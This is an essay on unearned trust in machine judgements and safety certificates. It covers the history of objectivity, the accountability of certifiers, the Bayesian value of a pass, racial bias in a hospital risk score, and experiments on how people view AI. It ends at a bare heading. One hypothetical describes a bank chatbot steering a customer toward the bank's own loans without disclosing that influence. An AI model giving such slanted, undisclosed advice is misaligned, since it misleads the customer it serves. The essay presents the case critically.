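# Unearned trust in machine judgements and safety certificates

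## Objectivity, accountability and what a certificate is worth as evidence

Unearned credibility is belief in a verdict or certificate beyond what the evidence for its accuracy supports. For example, a court may accept a reading because an instrument produced it, or a buyer may accept a product because it carries a seal. Historians, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have each studied part of the problem. Much of the trust people place in instruments and inspectors is well earned, so researchers need a way to measure trust against evidence as well as a record of failures.

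X-ray images are an early example of unearned trust in a machine. They began to reach courtrooms around the turn of the twentieth century, and surgeons feared they would be used against them in malpractice suits. The historians of science Daston and Galison (1992) collected the surgeons' complaints in *The Image of Objectivity*. An X-ray image changes with the relative position of the tube, the plate and the limb, so an operator could exaggerate a deformity through carelessness or on purpose. Jurors saw only something like a photograph, and most people assumed that photographs do not lie. One doctor protested that being useful did not make the X-ray infallible. He expected lawyers to claim it was infallible anyway, and some judges and juries to accept the claim.

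Shareholders are in much the same position when they receive a company's audited accounts. An audit assesses a system or organisation against stated expectations. In this case, outside accountants check a company's books against accounting rules. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Theodore Porter (1996) points out that very few American shareholders know how to read these accounts and that many of the numbers do not mean what they appear to mean. He adds that legal accounts can be thoroughly misleading. An accountant who suspects that a client with a healthy-looking balance sheet is close to bankruptcy has several reasons to leave that opinion out of the printed statement.

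The X-ray plate and the audited accounts are both impersonal in form. Nobody seems to be offering an opinion, and readers take that as evidence of accuracy. Sometimes it is, but the word "objective" makes it hard to tell when.

### Four things "objective" can mean

A speed camera illustrates four meanings of objectivity. It is *accurate* if it records the car's actual speed. It is *impartial* if it treats the mayor's car like everyone else's. It is *rule-bound* if it flashes at the same threshold every time, so that a second camera of the same design would catch the same drivers. It is *free of visible judgement* because the driver receives a number and a photograph, with no police officer's opinion.

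A speed camera that reads ten kilometres an hour too high is impartial, rule-bound and free of visible judgement, but it is wrong about every car that passes. An experienced sergeant who estimates speed by eye might be right most of the time without following any rule that anyone could write down.

Daston and Galison describe present usage of the word "objectivity" as "hopelessly but interestingly confused", because people apply it to empirical reliability, procedural correctness and emotional detachment. They argue that these ideas have separate histories and only later fused into one concept. They trace one component, mechanical objectivity, which is the ideal of removing personal judgement by following a fixed procedure or instrument. Mechanical objectivity does not by itself guarantee accuracy, and their best evidence for this comes from people who chose it despite knowing about this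 limitation.

Eighteenth-century makers of scientific atlases, the illustrated reference volumes from which anatomists, botanists and astronomers learned what a normal specimen looks like, were proud of their judgement. They picked the typical specimen, or improved on it, and thought this skill made the book valuable. In the second half of the nineteenth century, their successors came to see the same skill as a temptation to see what their theories led them to expect. They turned to cameras and self-recording instruments, which they valued for recording without the influence of theory. The French physiologist E.J. Marey hoped that automatically drawn curves would give science the "language of the phenomena themselves".

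The photographs were often worse guides than the drawings. Many were blurred, all the early ones lacked colour, and they showed details that the reader's own specimen would not have. Erwin Christeller, who published an atlas of healthy and diseased organs in 1927, granted that drawings had many virtues that photographs lacked, but held that photographs were far superior as proof. He removed dust and cracks from his plates but left in the torn fringes of tissue, because he thought it his duty to show the limits of the technique. Daston and Galison conclude that when atlas makers had to choose between accuracy and avoiding any suspicion of subjectivity, they often gave up accuracy.

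Francis Galton's composite portraits of 1878 went wrong in another way. Galton exposed one photographic plate to the faces of several criminals in turn, to produce a typical criminal face without an artist's help, and he praised the result for its "mechanical precision". The averaging may well have been precise, but it could not show whether violent criminals have a face in common, and the mechanical method drew attention away from that question.

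Astronomers of the same period also took the observer out of the result, but they first measured how large the observer's effect was. An observer had to press a button when a star crossed a wire, and some people habitually pressed early and others late. Observatories worked out each person's constant difference, the "personal equation", and corrected for it, whereas Christeller's torn edges came with no measurement of how much a person had affected the result.

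Atlases are a narrow base for a general history of objectivity, and Daston and Galison picked them partly because they show so plainly what the ideal sacrifices. But the atlases do establish that work can in practice follow rules without being accurate, even when careful people want both. They also show that attempts to eliminate judgement tend to shift it elsewhere. Rudolf Grashey, whose atlas of normal X-ray images went through six printings between 1905 and 1939, found that healthy bones vary too much for any one picture to represent the normal. He published a range of unusual but healthy cases, which he compared to wanted posters, and left the diagnosis to the reader.

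Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a verdict such as "safe" always requires judgement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*. Evidence never removes all chance of error, so anyone who accepts a hypothesis has to decide how bad it would be to be wrong. For a drug regulator, how much evidence is enough depends on how they weigh the deaths from side effects if they approve a drug too easily against the deaths from disease if they refuse it too easily.

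Two philosophers argued that individual scientists need not make ethical choices when they test hypotheses. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they can just report how probable it is. Isaac Levi replied in 1960 that a profession's conventions, such as rejecting a hypothesis at the 5% significance level, settle the matter before any individual scientist has to make an ethical choice. Neither reply helps much with certificates. A pass is an acceptance, so Jeffrey's approach would require certifiers to publish probabilities instead of passes. Levi's moves the choice from the inspector to the committee that wrote the standard, where readers are even less likely to notice it. Heather Douglas, writing in 2000 about experiments on dioxin and cancer in rats, found value judgements at an even earlier stage. Experts disagreed about which tissue samples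 were cancerous, and someone had to decide how to classify the disputed ones.

### Why officials turn to numbers

Christeller distrusted himself, whereas the officials in Porter's history faced distrust from others. Porter set out the argument in his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*, whose title he has since more or less admitted is a little misleading. Looking back after twenty-five years in an essay of the same name, he describes his story as one of "ineluctable distrust" more than of spontaneous trust. Officials put complications aside, fairly consciously, because outsiders had stopped accepting their judgement, not out of enthusiasm for calculation.

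Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. The Corps had its own ideas about good sites, and it settled much else by negotiating with politicians. A 1936 act then required it to find that the benefits of any flood-control project exceeded the costs before starting work. Electric utilities and railways, which resented publicly built competition, sent people to congressional hearings to attack the figures. They made the Corps explain its sampling methods, freight forecasts and assumptions about interest rates. By Porter's account, the critics won few of these disputes, but they made the engineers' discretion very hard to defend.

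Rival agencies did more harm, as when the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which builds irrigation dams, both wanted to build the same large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice depend on whether irrigation or flood control would bring the larger benefit, but each agency counted benefits its own way and they got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the agencies fought openly for more than a decade. Uniform methods of counting benefits seemed the only way to prevent another such fight.

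Uniform methods could end the quarrel whether or not the forecasts of benefits came true. That is the most useful thing in Porter's history for anyone who has to read an official number: a procedure can survive because it stops arguments, and its survival is then weak evidence that it is right. (Weak, not worthless, since the utilities would have pounced on a really gross error.)

Some leaders of American accountancy resisted the same pressure in the 1920s and 1930s. They argued that numbers alone are often misleading, that accountancy is an art of interpretation, and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgement. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in accounts without standard categories, and the regulators prevailed. Shareholders got comparable figures but lost the expert's view of what the figures did not show. Accountants still used much judgement,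 hidden behind what looked like routine computation. Porter finds something similar in the economists who later took over cost-benefit analysis. Others let them take part in public decisions on the assumption that the rules, not the economists, determined the answer.

His evidence explains why institutions adopt numbers. It is less useful for judging how far ordinary readers believe those numbers, or whether they would believe a named expert less, which are questions for experiments.

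Fixed rules can still be justified, and Porter gives income tax as an example. If the state merely asked people for a fair share, they would plead hardship or point to their other contributions to society. He concedes that a panel of wise officials who set each person's tax by judgement might conceivably do better than the tax code, but their decisions would vary sharply from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power.

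In the interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter and Florin discuss welfare officials who hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. Porter expects such officials to respond to the suffering of people close to them, and thinks the arrangement is especially bad for anyone they see as different, even when nobody bears any ill will. He calls a measurement objective here if any two experts would have agreed on it. Such a measurement protects people who have no friends in the office. He would still let professional discretion temper the rules, because the people who write them cannot foresee every case.

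Rules also give critics something to check. Once the Corps had announced a cost-benefit standard, its opponents could hold it to that standard in hearings and in court, which they could hardly have done with an engineer's feel for a river. But the more widely a rule is used, the more harm its flaws can do. Ten inspectors who follow the same faulty checklist will all miss the same thing, whereas if they relied on judgement they would make different mistakes and some would catch what others missed.

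### Who answers for a verdict

An official who has followed the procedure can point to it when something goes wrong, which is why accuracy and accountability should be distinguished. Accountability means being identifiable, having to give reasons to those affected, and facing consequences for error. Having someone accountable for a verdict is neither necessary nor sufficient for the verdict to be accurate.

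*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a standard treatment from public administration, uses a related definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office, superior or journalist. The actor must explain to the forum what they did and why it was right. The forum may question that explanation and judge it, and the actor may be punished or rewarded as a result.

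The three-part definition differs from Bovens's in two ways that matter for machines and certificates. Bovens assumes that the actor is already known. With a machine's verdict, the actor may be hard to identify, because the builder, the operator and the official who acted on the output can each point to the others, so being identifiable has to be a separate part of the definition. His forum also need not include the people a decision hurt, so a certifier that explains itself only to its regulator could meet his definition and still owe the injured person nothing.

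Two other points in Bovens's analysis carry over unchanged. First, transparency is not enough for accountability, because when a company puts its test results on a website, no particular body has to examine them. Second, the organisation must face possible consequences, though these can be informal. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can still be very effective in securing redress. Bovens argues that without possible consequences, an organisation is only supplying information, without committing itself to anything.

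Surgeons who worried about X-rays seem to have understood early that an image is better evidence when someone is accountable for it. Daston and Galison report that a New York doctor wanted sworn witnesses to testify in court to the exact placement of the instruments and the patient. A sworn witness can be identified, cross-examined and imprisoned for lying. The proposal would have given the X-ray plate this accountability, which it lacked, without changing the image.

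Certificates divide the work among more people. A certificate is a statement by a certifier that a product, structure or system met stated requirements at a stated time. Take the lift in an office block:

- The *party examined* is the company that owns the lift. It often chooses the inspector and pays the bill.
- The *certifier* is the inspection firm that examines the lift and issues the certificate.
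- The *accreditor* is the body that examines the inspection firm and declares it competent. It may never see the lift.
- The *relying reader* is whoever acts on the certificate, for instance a business that rents the tenth floor.
- The *person who bears the harm* is the courier who is in the lift when the cable gives way.

One person can hold two of these positions. For example, a shareholder both reads the audited accounts and loses the money. But the courier has probably never seen the certificate, did not choose the inspector and has no contract with anyone on the list. A complaint from the courier would have to pass through several people before it reached someone who must give a reason.

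### What a pass is worth

Suppose the business on the tenth floor wants to know how much the lift certificate should reassure it. The answer depends on a comparison that the certificate almost never prints: how often safe things pass, against how often unsafe things pass. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the relation in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe)

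The odds that the item is safe are called the prior odds before anyone looks at the certificate and the posterior odds afterwards. P(pass | safe) is the probability that a safe item passes, and P(pass | unsafe) is the probability that an unsafe item passes. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Let 80% of systems of some kind be safe, so that the prior odds are 4 to 1, and let 95% of the safe ones pass. If 20% of the unsafe ones pass too, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. The posterior odds are 4 × 4.75 = 19 to 1, and belief in safety should rise from 80% to 95%. If 80% of the unsafe ones pass, the ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. The posterior odds are then only 4.75 to 1, and belief should rise to about 83%. Counting 1,000 systems gives the same result without the odds:

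| | Strict certifier | Lax certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass (of 800) | 760 | 760 |
| Unsafe systems that pass (of 200) | 40 | 160 |
| Certificates issued | 800 | 920 |
| Share of certified systems that are safe | 95% | about 83% |

The two certificates can have the same wording, stamp and accreditor's logo, so they look identical to the reader. Safe systems are equally likely to pass with either certifier, so satisfied owners of safe systems would give both the same good report. The certifiers differ only in how many of the 200 unsafe systems they pass. If the lax certifier's standards fell further and it passed 95% of those, the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1 and its certificate would carry no information about safety, even if the inspectors had filled in the forms scrupulously. Repeated attempts at certification can have the same effect, since an unsafe system that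 fails once may pass on the third try.

The share of systems that are safe to begin with also matters. If only 20% are safe, a pass from the strict certifier raises the probability that a system is safe to about 54%. That is a large increase, but it leaves about a 46% chance that the system is unsafe, so the pass is still a weak reason to get into the lift. A reader who takes every certificate from a good certifier to mean a 95% chance of safety is ignoring how likely the system was to be safe before it was certified.

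Rudner's point also applies to the choice of pass mark. Suppose the strict certifier tightens its standard until only 5% of unsafe systems and 70% of safe ones pass. The likelihood ratio rises to 14, and a pass now warrants about 98% confidence that a system is safe. But 240 of the 800 safe systems fail, up from 40, and their owners lose sales or pay for repairs they did not need. Facts about lifts can't determine which standard is right. Somebody has to weigh the courier's safety against the owners' money, and the certificate doesn't show whether anybody did.

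The formula also assumes that "safe" means the kind of safety the reader cares about. Every test has a scope, meaning the properties, conditions and period it covers. An inspection of the cables in March has a high likelihood ratio for the cables that month, but its ratio for the door sensors in October may be close to 1.

Estimating P(pass | unsafe), the share of unsafe systems that pass, requires a way to identify unsafe systems without relying on the certifier's own verdicts. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper about AI systems that filter misinformation, describes the same problem. It argues that designers can confirm their filter is reliable only if they know that the items it flagged really were misinformation, and that they can know this only if the filter is reliable. The reasoning is circular unless they can establish one or the other independently. Physical products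 allow independent checks, because a tester can submit items with known faults and see how many pass, or investigators can count the certified items that later fail. Both methods cost money, and the second relies on failures that injure people.

Accountability might serve as a rough substitute where nobody has done that work. A certifier who would face a heavy penalty for each false pass has a motive to issue fewer of them, and a reader can reasonably take modest comfort from that. But fear of penalties can also lead certifiers to put less information in the certificate. The accountants Porter describes faced lawsuits from investors if they gave a favourable opinion that proved wrong, and one result was that accounts generally contained no such opinions.

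Unearned credibility is the gap between the belief a reader holds and the belief the evidence warrants. A tenant who holds the lax certificate and is 95% confident, as a careful inspector's certificate would justify, is about 12 percentage points too sure. The tenant thinks one certified system in twenty is unsafe, when the true figure is more than one in six. The gap remains even if the lift turns out to be sound, because it depends on the grounds for the belief and not on the outcome. Readers can also trust a certificate too little. A tenant who ignores the strict certificate and stays at 80% has disregarded good evidence and may pay for an unnecessary second inspection. Most readers can estimate neither P(pass | safe) nor P(pass | unsafe), and philosophers disagree about when someone in that position should still defer.

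## How human choices disappear into a machine's score

People make decisions at every stage of producing a computer-generated risk score, but a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell what they decided. The score usually names none of them, unlike a lift certificate, which names the firm that inspected the lift.

Many American hospitals run care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use software to rank patients by expected need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites an industry estimate that tools of this kind cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers obtained the inputs, outputs and prediction target of one widely used product,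 so they could examine every stage of how people made its score. Outsiders rarely get this access, and few records are as complete. The patient data date from 2013 to 2015, so the study doesn't show what hospitals use today.

### From a goal to a number

Someone first has to decide what to predict. The hospital wants to help the patients who would benefit most, but to estimate benefit it would have to compare how each patient would do with and without the programme. That is difficult, so health systems generally assume that the neediest patients will benefit most, and developers predict need instead. This assumption can be wrong, as with a comatose patient on a ventilator, who needs a great deal of care but would benefit little from a community health worker's call. A nurse who opens the ranked list sees names in order, with no sign that they could have been ranked by benefit instead.

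Programmers write the goal into the software as an objective function, a mathematical expression that the software is trained to maximize or minimize. *The Objective Function* (Moss, 2021) reports on nearly two years of fieldwork among applied machine-learning researchers. At one meeting, a senior researcher told his colleagues, as practical advice about choosing a goal, that "your objective function is subjective". Moss argues that the objective function then helps practitioners present their work as objective.

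No hospital database has a column for "need", so the developer also has to choose a measurable stand-in. This one chose the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. This was reasonable because insurers record spending carefully, sicker patients usually cost more, and the programme existed partly to save money. The developer could instead have chosen avoidable costs, meaning those of emergency visits and hospital stays, or the number of chronic conditions that flare up during the year. A doctor who reads "risk" could easily take it to mean the risk of illness rather than of high spending.

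Outside checks did not expose the difference. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used tools, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. A hospital that consulted the evaluation would not have learned whether cost was a good stand-in.

Next the developer selects the data. This product used the previous year's insurance claims, with the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that extra inputs can make a prediction worse when its target is a stand-in, although many developers believe they can only improve it. Suppose a court wants to predict crime but has data only on arrests. Two people have the same number of past arrests, and one of them lives where the police patrol heavily. If neighbourhood has little to do with offending,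 that person has probably committed fewer offences, because heavy policing leads to more arrests per offence. But a model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will give that person the higher score, because the police are more likely to arrest them again.

They also prove a general condition. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the stand-in, X the inputs already in the model and Z an extra input, and suppose the prediction is linear in Z. Leaving Z out reduces the mean squared error on Y if

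E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] is zero or has the opposite sign to E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)].

In words, among people who are alike on X, the extra input goes up with the stand-in, Y′, but not with the thing that matters, Y, or the reverse. Developers can calculate the input's covariance with Y′ from their data, but usually not its covariance with Y, because nobody recorded Y. They have to rely on an assumption that the user never sees. When Zanger-Tishler and his co-authors tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data, a cost model with 128 inputs found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year than a cost model with 150. The smaller model lacked past spending and demographic details.

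Leaving race out of a score is not necessarily neutral either. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* reports that, in the population it examined, a score that ignored race underestimated the risks of Black participants. They made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk, compared with 74.4% when the score included race.

A computer finds a model's weights during training, but people decide what kind of model to fit and which population's averages it should match. For SCORE2, a European score for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, researchers sorted Europe into four risk regions and adjusted the predictions to each region's average, according to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*. Two patients with identical measurements can therefore get different percentages if they live in different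 regions, and each is given only the percentage, without the map of regions behind it. Dutch analyses later found that the score did worse for people of low socioeconomic status and for people of non-Dutch origin, groups that a regional average does not single out.

Then someone sets a threshold. The hospital in the study automatically marked patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help. Nothing medical changes at the 97th percentile, and a hospital with more nurses could have set the threshold lower.

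A threshold, such as a certifier's pass mark, trades missed cases against false alarms. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, warns hospital staff about a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an external validation across 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for about 17% of patients without sepsis. An alert therefore multiplied the odds of sepsis by only about 1.9 (the likelihood ratio, 0.33 / 0.17), and only 12% of alerts were correct. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model before anyone published an independent evaluation, and their doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made the problem hard to notice.

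The last decision is what to call the result. A vendor can label the same ranking "high risk" or "likely to cost more than 97% of patients". Doctors who saw the second label would have known that the stand-in was cost.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at the same score. These measurements matter because the count of conditions is a stand-in for health that depends on doctors' diagnoses, and people who get less care may also get fewer diagnoses.

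The score predicted costs almost equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The paper lists possible reasons, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, but does not settle how much each contributes. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to underrate how ill Black patients were.

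One of the paper's two estimates of how much this mattered comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients marked for automatic enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the size of the gap, but no actual model produced the 46.5% figure.

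For the other estimate they trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Target of the model | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
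| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group also accounted for less of the total spending, so a hospital that cared only about its budget might have kept the cost model.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. In a trial on the manufacturer's data, the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, and the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%. They hoped to see the improvement in a later version of the product, but that is not evidence that hospitals ever received it. A news report in the AI Incident Database identifies the developer as Optum, which thanked the researchers but considered their conclusion "misleading". New York regulators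 told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

More recent work has re-examined the first decision, whether to predict need at all. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, followed 9,266 high-risk patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Some clinics ranked patients by predicted risk of a hospital or emergency visit, and others switched to ranking by how much the programme would reduce that risk. When the researchers ranked the same patients both ways, the top thirds shared only 20.4% of their members. The benefit ranking favoured people with newer diagnoses, refused prescriptions or a recent loss of reliable food. Staff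 received a monthly list without knowing which method had produced it. This is good experimental practice, but people who work from a score ordinarily don't know how it was produced either.

The clinics that switched had 92 fewer visits per 1,000 member-months than the roughly 188 the researchers expected. This is a remarkably large effect for reordering a list, and it calls for caution because the clinics weren't assigned at random and all but one of the researchers work for the company that provides the service. About 31% of patients ever took part, and the reported reduction among them was 208 visits per 1,000 member-months, which accounts for only about 64 of the 92. The rest would have to come from people who never completed a meeting with the care team, so something other than the ranking may have differed between the clinics. The small overlap between the lists doesn't depend on any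 of this, and it shows how much the choice of goal changes the list.

### The promise of algorithmic objectivity

These choices can mislead users, who often don't think of a score as the opinion of the people who designed it. The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie explains why in *The Relevance of Algorithms*, which discusses search engines, news feeds and lists of trending topics. He describes a "promise of algorithmic objectivity", in which providers present an algorithm's technical character as an assurance that it is impartial.

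Gillespie observes that nobody has an independent measure of which search results are most relevant. Engineers decide what looks right and adjust the system until it produces that, or they treat a quick click with no further search as a sign of satisfaction. The provider then describes the process as automatic and labels the output "top stories" or "best". This description makes the results more credible and lets the provider answer complaints by saying that no person chose them. Gillespie contrasts this with newspapers, which base their claim to objectivity on journalists' training and professional norms, while a search company bases its claim on a promise that people do not intervene in the results.

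Human choices always play some part in a machine's rankings. Google declined many requests to alter its results on the grounds that nobody should tamper with the algorithm, but it acted when a racist image of Michelle Obama reached the top of its image search. In 2009 more than 57,000 gay-friendly books vanished from Amazon's sales lists because an error put them in the "adult" category. Customers learned from the mistake that Amazon left adult books out of its sales ranking.

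Gillespie thinks Google's belief in its own objectivity is sincere and shapes how its engineers work. But even when a company's claim to be objective is true, it amounts only to mechanical objectivity. The hospital software was mechanically objective too, since it had no information about race and applied one formula to everybody. The nineteenth-century atlas makers at least knew they were giving up some accuracy for this kind of objectivity.

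In his essay, he uses examples to analyse how companies present their systems, but he leaves open how far users believe the presentation, which experiments would have to test. His point about relevance also doesn't apply to every score. There is no agreed standard for judging a search ranking, but critics of the hospital score could compare it with blood tests.

### Decimals, ranks and risk bands

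A score can also seem more certain than it is because of how it is displayed. Suppose a tool estimates a patient's chance of going into hospital this year from past patients with similar records. For Anna it finds 60, 14 of whom went into hospital, and prints 23.3%. For Ben it finds a different 60, 12 of whom did, and prints 20.0%. The programme accepts anyone above 22%, so Anna is "high risk" and gets a nurse, while Ben is "moderate risk" and gets a leaflet.

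Each score is based on only 60 past patients, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 35% for Anna and from about 12% to 32% for Ben. Reporting the scores to one decimal place implies that the tool is precise to a tenth of a percentage point, but each interval is about 20 points wide. The tool ranks Anna's risk above Ben's, but based on these counts alone, the chance that her risk really is higher is only about two in three. The risk bands then place the two patients in different categories on this weak evidence. If two fewer of the 60 past patients behind Anna's score had gone into hospital, she would have had the same score as Ben and received the same leaflet.

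A doctor can't tell from a 97th-percentile score whether a patient is ill, because three patients in every hundred will always be in the top 3%, however healthy the population is.

Developers can print the interval, and more data will narrow it. With 6,000 similar patients and the same rate, Anna's interval would shrink to about one point either side. But it would still be an interval for hospital visits, not illness. If Anna goes to hospital often because she lives next door to one, the interval may be far off as an estimate of how ill she is. The cost model in the Obermeyer study used data from tens of thousands of patients and predicted cost well, but nobody could have detected the gap in illness from an interval around its cost predictions.

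### Answers without an author

In 2014 the *New York Times* launched a news feed and promised that its editors, not algorithms, would choose what appeared in it. In *So Who Edits Google?*, Alcala (2014) pointed out that algorithms also contain editorial judgement, but that Google and Facebook have no masthead, the list of responsible editors that a newspaper prints. A search engine at least sends readers to pages that other people have written, whereas a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes the answer itself, so the reader may have no author to look up.

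People shape that answer at several points. A company chooses a large body of text and trains the model to predict how it continues. Then human raters, or other models that follow written guidelines, compare alternative answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Finally, the company or one of its business customers writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user normally does not see.

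In a hypothetical case, a customer asks a bank's chatbot whether to combine several debts into one loan. The raters who helped train the chatbot liked warm, confident answers, and the bank has instructed it to mention the bank's own loans and avoid discussing competitors. The customer gets three friendly paragraphs in favour of a loan, with nothing to show which sentences come from general financial knowledge, which from the raters' taste and which from the bank's instructions. A human adviser at the bank would have the same incentives, but the customer would know who employed the adviser and could ask about commission.

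Training on preferences also relies on a stand-in. Developers want good answers but measure approval, much as the hospital wanted to find need but measured cost. Raters usually approve of good answers, but a rater who can't check a claim may reward the answer that sounds right.

A well-formed sentence reads just as smoothly when the evidence behind it is weak, so a written answer can hide uncertainty in the same way as a score without a confidence interval. Most chatbots also pick their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different advice the second time, and a user who asks only once doesn't see the variation. Some companies publish the principles they train their chatbots to follow or the standing instructions they give them, which lets outsiders criticise the general policy but doesn't show how it shaped a particular answer.

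### When a rule is easier to correct than a person

Defenders of scores can reply that an explicit rule gives critics something to check, as the Army Corps of Engineers found, and that the rule's owner can correct it for everyone at once. When people use their own discretion, their reasons are hidden too, often even from themselves.

The hospital study supports them. Its doctors saw extra information about their patients and could depart from the ranking. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled people at random among those with similar scores. That difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%. So the doctors corrected little of the bias, much less than changing what the algorithm predicts would have. Obermeyer drew the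 same lesson in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, where he called for audits before such products reach patients and said that medicine needs AI to handle so many variables.

Checks also need less data now. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the hospital case with 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. The method estimates how many examples a neural network needs to learn each group's records. If two groups with the same "high risk" label differ on this measure, the label probably means different things for them. When total cost defined high risk, the estimate for one racial group was about 39% larger than for the other. When chronic conditions defined it, the researchers found no clear difference. But they already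 knew the right answer in this case, and the method can only compare targets that somebody has recorded.

The reply therefore holds only under fairly demanding conditions. Obermeyer's team had the inputs, the outputs, the target and a separate measure of illness, and the manufacturer was willing to rerun the analysis. They warn that other developers may not do the same. Vendors usually keep such systems secret, and a defendant facing the output of forensic DNA software may get nothing comparable. Secrecy sometimes has a decent justification. Gillespie notes that a search company that published its criteria would show people how to cheat their way to the top of its results. But he also notes that such companies can change their systems at any time without users seeing a difference, so even a careful audit may describe a rule no longer in use.

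Language models meet the conditions only in part. Nobody can work out a model's loan policy by reading its billions of numerical weights. But testers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing only the customer's name or postcode, which would be impractical with a loan officer. If the answers differ, the testers have found a fault that might have stayed hidden for years in a human office. The company then has to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions, and the testers have to run the test again, because fixing one fault can introduce another.

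## What experiments show about trust in machines and in certificates

Porter and Gillespie did not settle how much ordinary people believe a machine, or whether they would believe a person less. Psychologists and economists have tested this, usually by giving volunteers the same advice or decision under different labels. The results are more mixed than the histories suggest, and they are weakest for certificates.

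### What people expect of a machine

*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) describes three preregistered experiments, for which the researchers published their plans before collecting data. In the first, 100 people rated either a typical person or an AI on a scale from 1 (decides by feeling) to 9 (decides by reason). The AI averaged 8.35 and the person 4.33. Whether participants rated a person or an AI accounted for 73% of the variation in the ratings, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

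A scale like this forces people to choose between reason and feeling, so in the second experiment the researchers asked 101 people to rate each separately. They then subtracted the reason score from the feeling score, which gave a number from −8 (all reason) to 8 (all feeling). The average was −5.78 for the AI and 1.68 for the typical person.

The third experiment tested whether the label changes behaviour when money is at stake. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. All 626 participants received the same low offer of ten cents out of a dollar, which half believed came from a person and half from an AI. Of those who believed it came from an AI, 49.2% accepted, compared with 37.5% of those who believed it came from a person, a difference of about 12 percentage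 points (95% interval roughly 4 to 19).

People put up with treatment from an AI that they would have refused from a person. The researchers think that participants reasoned more coolly because they believed their opponent was rational. But the researchers asked about that belief only after people had chosen, so some participants may have made up a reason to fit their choice. The researchers also concede that people may expect less fairness from a machine, in which case there is little point in punishing it.

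The belief was also much weaker in the game. Participants who had just received ten cents from an AI rated it −1.27 on average, still on the side of reason but far from −5.78. The questions were worded slightly differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people hold a strong stereotype of AI in general and revise it when a particular AI does something they dislike.

None of these questions were about the AI's accuracy. A person can believe that a machine never gets angry and also that it often gets things wrong. The ratings show that people associate machines with impartiality and an absence of visible judgement, but only other experiments can show whether people also trust the machines' verdicts. Most of the volunteers were Europeans or Americans paid through online survey services. Acceptance may be higher in countries such as India, where many people see AI as something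 to aspire to.

### Choosing a machine and judging its decisions

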